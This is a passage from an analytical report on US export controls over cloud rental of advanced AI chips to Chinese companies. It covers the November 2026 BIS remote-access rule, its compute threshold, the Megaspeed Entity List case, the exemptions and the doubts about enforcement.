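The gap became more obvious as BIS tightened its rules on hardware. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has its ultimate parent there, even if the chips are going to a third country. According to CM Trade Law, BIS's decision not to enforce other chip rules left exporters unsure whether this requirement still applied, so BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

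An exporter needed a licence to deliver 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan, but the subsidiary could generally rent the same number from a Japanese company without a licence. Shenzhen University relied on the same distinction between delivery and rental when it used A100s and H100s through AWS, since the chips still belonged to AWS. AWS would have had no reason to reject the university on a payment check, because it was a real institution with money to spend.

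### Megaspeed and the limits of checking payment

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows that a customer's wealth reveals little about where chips will end up. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) quotes Bloomberg figures showing that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed describes itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner. A seller concerned only with being paid would presumably have welcomed its business.

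US officials suspected that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 into potential export-control violations. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

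A week later, BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place.

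No court has found that Megaspeed broke the law, and the company denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance.

The other listed firms include Swiftdata (Megaspeed's parent) and a Singapore company owned by China's Alibaba. Liang reports that the Alibaba company had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. The arrangement doesn't show that Alibaba received or rented any of the chips.

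The investigation is about chips that may have physically gone to China, so it isn't evidence of illicit rentals. But a cloud provider checking a restricted customer could face similarly confusing links between companies. Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director, and when *Straits Times* reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November, they found an interior design firm. A credit check based on company accounts could easily miss these details.

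Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the government listing. The decision came only a month after Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and their request may well have prompted it.

The listing has also affected data centres outside the US. Malaysia advised its operators not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice goes further than the listing, which mainly restricts what companies can supply to the firms.

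### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is there. These companies don't have to be on the Entity List for the rule to apply. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

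The licence requirement covers sending chips abroad, moving them from one foreign country to another, and transferring them within a foreign country. A volume counts as significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 760 H100s. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some large rentals to Chinese companies may continue with its permission.

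Suppose a Japanese cloud company buys 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese developer, its only Chinese customer. The rental is below the limit, so the supplier doesn't need a licence. If the developer later asks for 800, the Japanese company must get a licence before agreeing, even though the chips won't move. Whoever makes the change needs the licence, including an operator that had no part in the original export.

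Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". A provider that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two would probably take this threat seriously, even if it had no office in the US.

Suppliers also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts doesn't apply.

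The table compares five ways in which a Chinese company might try to get the use of H100s.

| What the Chinese company wants | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s delivered to China | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s delivered to its subsidiary in Japan | Yes | Yes |
| To rent 1,000 H100s from a Japanese company in Japan | Generally no | Yes |
| To rent 500 H100s from the same company | Generally no | No, if it is the only such customer |
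| To rent 1,000 H100s in a US data centre | Generally no | Probably no |

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. A Malaysian start-up with no Chinese owners or customers could therefore have more trouble buying chips than an American company operating in Malaysia.

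### What suppliers have to find out

The licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, but US export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer if a company ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. A provider that rents out 1,000 GPUs and chooses not to ask who the customer's parent company is would be taking a serious risk.

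BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. For large rentals, this due diligence is closer to what Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 than to a payment check. A chip seller also needs some idea of who will rent the servers before it ships them to the Japanese cloud company.

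The licence requirement depends on where the renter or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so some Chinese ownership doesn't automatically trigger it. If a Chinese investor has a 20% stake in a Singapore company, the supplier should look into it, but might reasonably conclude that the company is Singaporean and that no licence is needed.

A front company with independent owners is harder to deal with. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly, so it should apply if the front company resells the access to one. But the provider may not know about the resale. Asking who is paying, who will log in and where the engineers work would help more than requesting another copy of the company's registration.

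The Japanese cloud company has a commercial reason not to ask, since 800 H100s bring in about $17.5 million a year at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour each. The rule may mainly help by giving the company a reason to ask, because losing access to the next generation of chips could cost it more than losing one customer.

### How many GPUs the limit allows

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The standard data-centre H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

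A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. This is consistent with the AWS figure used earlier, that a B200 is up to 2.25 times as fast as an H100.

Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which apply only when half the numbers in certain calculations are zero. TPP excludes these higher speeds. Someone who mistakenly used them would think the limit was about 380 H100s.

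The H100 figure is also consistent with an official one. In January 2026, BIS set a separate limit of 21,000 TPP for chips it might allow into China, and gave the H200, which is about as fast as an H100, as an example of a chip below that limit.

The calculation for each chip is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

B200s usually come in machines of eight, so it would take 42 machines to exceed the limit. Renting that many for a weekend would cost about $230,000 at AWS's list price.

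The limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at once, much like a GPU quota, and doesn't seem to depend on how long they use it. A customer with 750 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, nearly half the estimated total used to train GPT-4, without reaching the limit. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for three days would exceed it on the first day, despite getting only about a hundredth as many operations from the whole rental.

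The provider knows how many chips it is renting out before the work starts, so it doesn't have to wait for a running total. The limit also covers short, intense rentals that could train a small but dangerous model. But a patient developer can do a lot with 750 H100s, especially if it already has other chips at home.

### Linked data centres and small customers

Computing power in separate buildings can count towards the same limit. Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centres" as sites connected to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in each of two linked sites would have to count all 800.

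It is less clear whether sites count as linked when the customer connects them. Developers can train some models over ordinary internet connections, as described earlier. Two sites owned by unrelated companies may not count as linked just because one customer trains a model across both, and the companies may not know about each other. A customer could also run separate experiments in several places without connecting them.

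It also isn't entirely clear which customers' use an operator has to add together. BIS refers to computing for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would make most sense if all their Chinese customers counted together. The firm also advises companies to comment on how use is added up toward the limit.

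The answer matters a great deal for clouds with open sign-up. If the limit applied to each customer separately, a provider could ignore anyone with fewer than about 760 H100s. If all Chinese customers counted together, 95 of them with eight H100s each would reach it. The provider would then need some idea of who owned even its small customers, which would revive the argument over whether a $39 identity check is worth the cost.

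### Why the rule does little about fraud and hijacking

Most of the accounts in earlier sections are nowhere near the limit.

| Account | GPUs | TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AWS account with the usual GPU quota | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One eight-GPU machine on AWS | 8 B200s | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| New Nebius account in one region | 64 H100s and H200s | 1.0 million | 8.4% |
| The design firm's full quota | 80 B200s | 2.9 million | 24% |
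| The 1,000-GPU contract | 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | 132% |

A fraudster who used the eight-GPU machine for a weekend could run up a $5,500 bill without coming close to needing a licence. Raising that account's limit from zero to one machine is therefore a serious decision for AWS's fraud team, though of little concern to BIS.

The licence requirement also depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it wouldn't have applied to Parks, who lived in Nebraska and used American companies. Even if a Chinese criminal hijacked an account with 800 H100s, the provider would believe it was still serving the original customer and wouldn't know that it needed a licence.

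Lowering the limit wouldn't solve this. If BIS set it at eight H100s, providers would have to investigate a huge number of honest customers, and an intruder would still appear under the victim's name. Multi-factor authentication and a quick shutdown would help far more.

The rule might also not affect Shenzhen University. It would apply only if the university's rental exceeded the limit, perhaps when combined with rentals by other Chinese customers in the same data centre. That seems unlikely for a university project, unless the data centre had many such customers. The university's case helped make the gap widely known, but the rule mainly concerns much larger rentals.

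### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't cover "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or videos. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption should spare some large Chinese companies, and the providers that serve them, a lot of paperwork.

This exemption would be hard to check. Companies also train recommender systems on GPUs, so a tool that can tell training from other work wouldn't necessarily show whether a customer was training a recommender or a general-purpose model. The two may differ in memory use and traffic, but the experiments described earlier didn't test whether a provider could use those differences to enforce the exemption.

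A provider could ask for a description of the system and compare it with the customer's business and with measurements from the provider's own machines. If a video company reserved 5,000 GPUs for recommendations and then asked for help training a chatbot, the provider would have a good reason to investigate. Without a clue like that, it would mostly have to trust the customer.

### Data centres inside the United States

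At first sight, it is unclear how far the rule applies inside the US. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located" when it describes the licence requirement, but to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres elsewhere in the same document. Its press release was about data centres in third countries.

The rule most likely does not cover data centres inside the US. The licence requirement applies when someone exports chips, moves them between foreign countries or transfers them within a foreign country. If Nvidia sells 1,000 H100s to a company in Virginia, and that company rents them to a developer in Shanghai, no one has exported or transferred the chips in any of these ways. The phrase "wherever located" probably means that the foreign data centre can be in any country, including a close ally.

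This would create an odd distinction based on where the chips are. A Chinese developer renting 1,000 H100s in Tokyo would need a provider with a licence, while one renting the same number in Virginia might need only a valid means of payment. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to identify the developer, but Commerce never put it into force.

One could argue for treating American data centres differently because US investigators can visit them more easily, and the government can order their operators to hand over records or stop a service if it has the legal power. But the government would first have to know about the customer. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, the location of the chips shouldn't matter very much.

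### The conditions for sending chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already attached know-your-customer conditions to some chip exports in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it handles license applications to export the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China, from normally refusing them to deciding case by case. The B200 is too powerful to qualify for case-by-case review.

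An exporter seeking one of these licences has to obtain a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS. The procedures must prevent military users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List from using the chips remotely. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also list all intended remote users located in, headquartered in or ultimately owned from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

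The list has no minimum size, so a Chinese university renting a single H200 would have to be on it, although the same university could rent hundreds in Japan without triggering the November rule. The January conditions are stricter in this respect, but they apply only to chips exported under this policy.

A recipient that rents out the chips must also promise that, unless BIS agrees, it will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to users not named on the licence. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

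The conditions also cap a chip's total exports to China and Macau, measured in total processing performance (TPP), at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the US. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment, and the exporter must describe the recipient's physical security.

The remote-user checks depend heavily on the recipient. An American exporter can ask a Chinese cloud company for its KYC procedures but will struggle to tell whether the company follows them. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the exporter's statements. It doesn't explain how it would find a prohibited user whom the Chinese company left off the list.

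The two rules are also somewhat inconsistent. Under the January policy, a Chinese company might get permission to receive H200s in China, but BIS would normally refuse to let it receive them at its own site abroad. The November rule again allows a case-by-case decision if the company rents the chips from someone else abroad.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

BIS argues that remote access to the chips should be controlled similarly to shipping them. Heim and Egan's 2023 submission supports the idea that such control is possible. A licence requirement gives providers a reason to use their power to cut customers off.

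In defense of their enforcement record, the Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They also say penalties in export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

These figures cover export controls in general and smuggled chips in particular, and charges aren't convictions. Finding an unlicensed rental requires different evidence. An inspector can check for smuggling by visiting a data centre to see whether the chips are there. If the chips are being rented out, they may all be where they should be, so the inspector has to study contracts, payments and login records to find out who is using them.

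Critics doubt that Commerce has pursued even the smuggling cases firmly enough. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), *The New York Times* and Bloomberg reported that Commerce's Megaspeed investigation stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that Commerce had delayed putting the company on the Entity List.

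The two departments rejected what they called inaccurate reporting and said the Justice Department took over the criminal case after the inspection in June 2025. That doesn't explain why the listing took until November 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

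The remote-access rule's authorship has raised further doubts. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule has the same legal force whoever wrote it, but BIS staff still have to interpret it, answer companies' questions and decide on licences.

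BIS also issued the rule without first asking for public comments, using powers under a 2018 export-control law (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and train models before the rule took effect. But without one, companies could not point out unclear wording beforehand, such as on how to count small customers. They can still comment until 19 January 2027.

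Some operators may also worry about their past rentals. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects for Chinese companies "contestable". A provider that relied on the 2009 and 2014 guidance has a good argument that it believed its rentals were lawful. That guidance helps much less with a large new contract, although the Wiley alert notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

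It is too early to judge the rule's results. The rule was less than three weeks old in early December, and existing services still had more than two months to obtain a licence. The number of licences BIS grants or refuses will be useful evidence, but it won't include providers that failed to apply because they didn't know, or preferred not to know, who their customers were.

### What Congress could add

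The Remote Access Security Act, the House-passed bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly, does not appear to have become law by early December. BIS has shown that it can restrict many rentals without the act by attaching conditions to the chips, but only when someone exports or transfers a chip abroad. The act could let BIS write a rule for data centres in Virginia as well as Tokyo. The act would also make the November rule harder to challenge on the grounds that BIS had previously considered cloud computing outside its regulations.

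The act wouldn't automatically close the gap, because BIS would still have to decide which customers and how many chips to cover. Providers would also need to find out who their customers were, which the Cloud Security Act, as introduced, doesn't appear to require.

As of 3 December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Adding the controls to a bill that Congress passes every year could be quicker than passing them separately, but negotiators might drop them from the final text.
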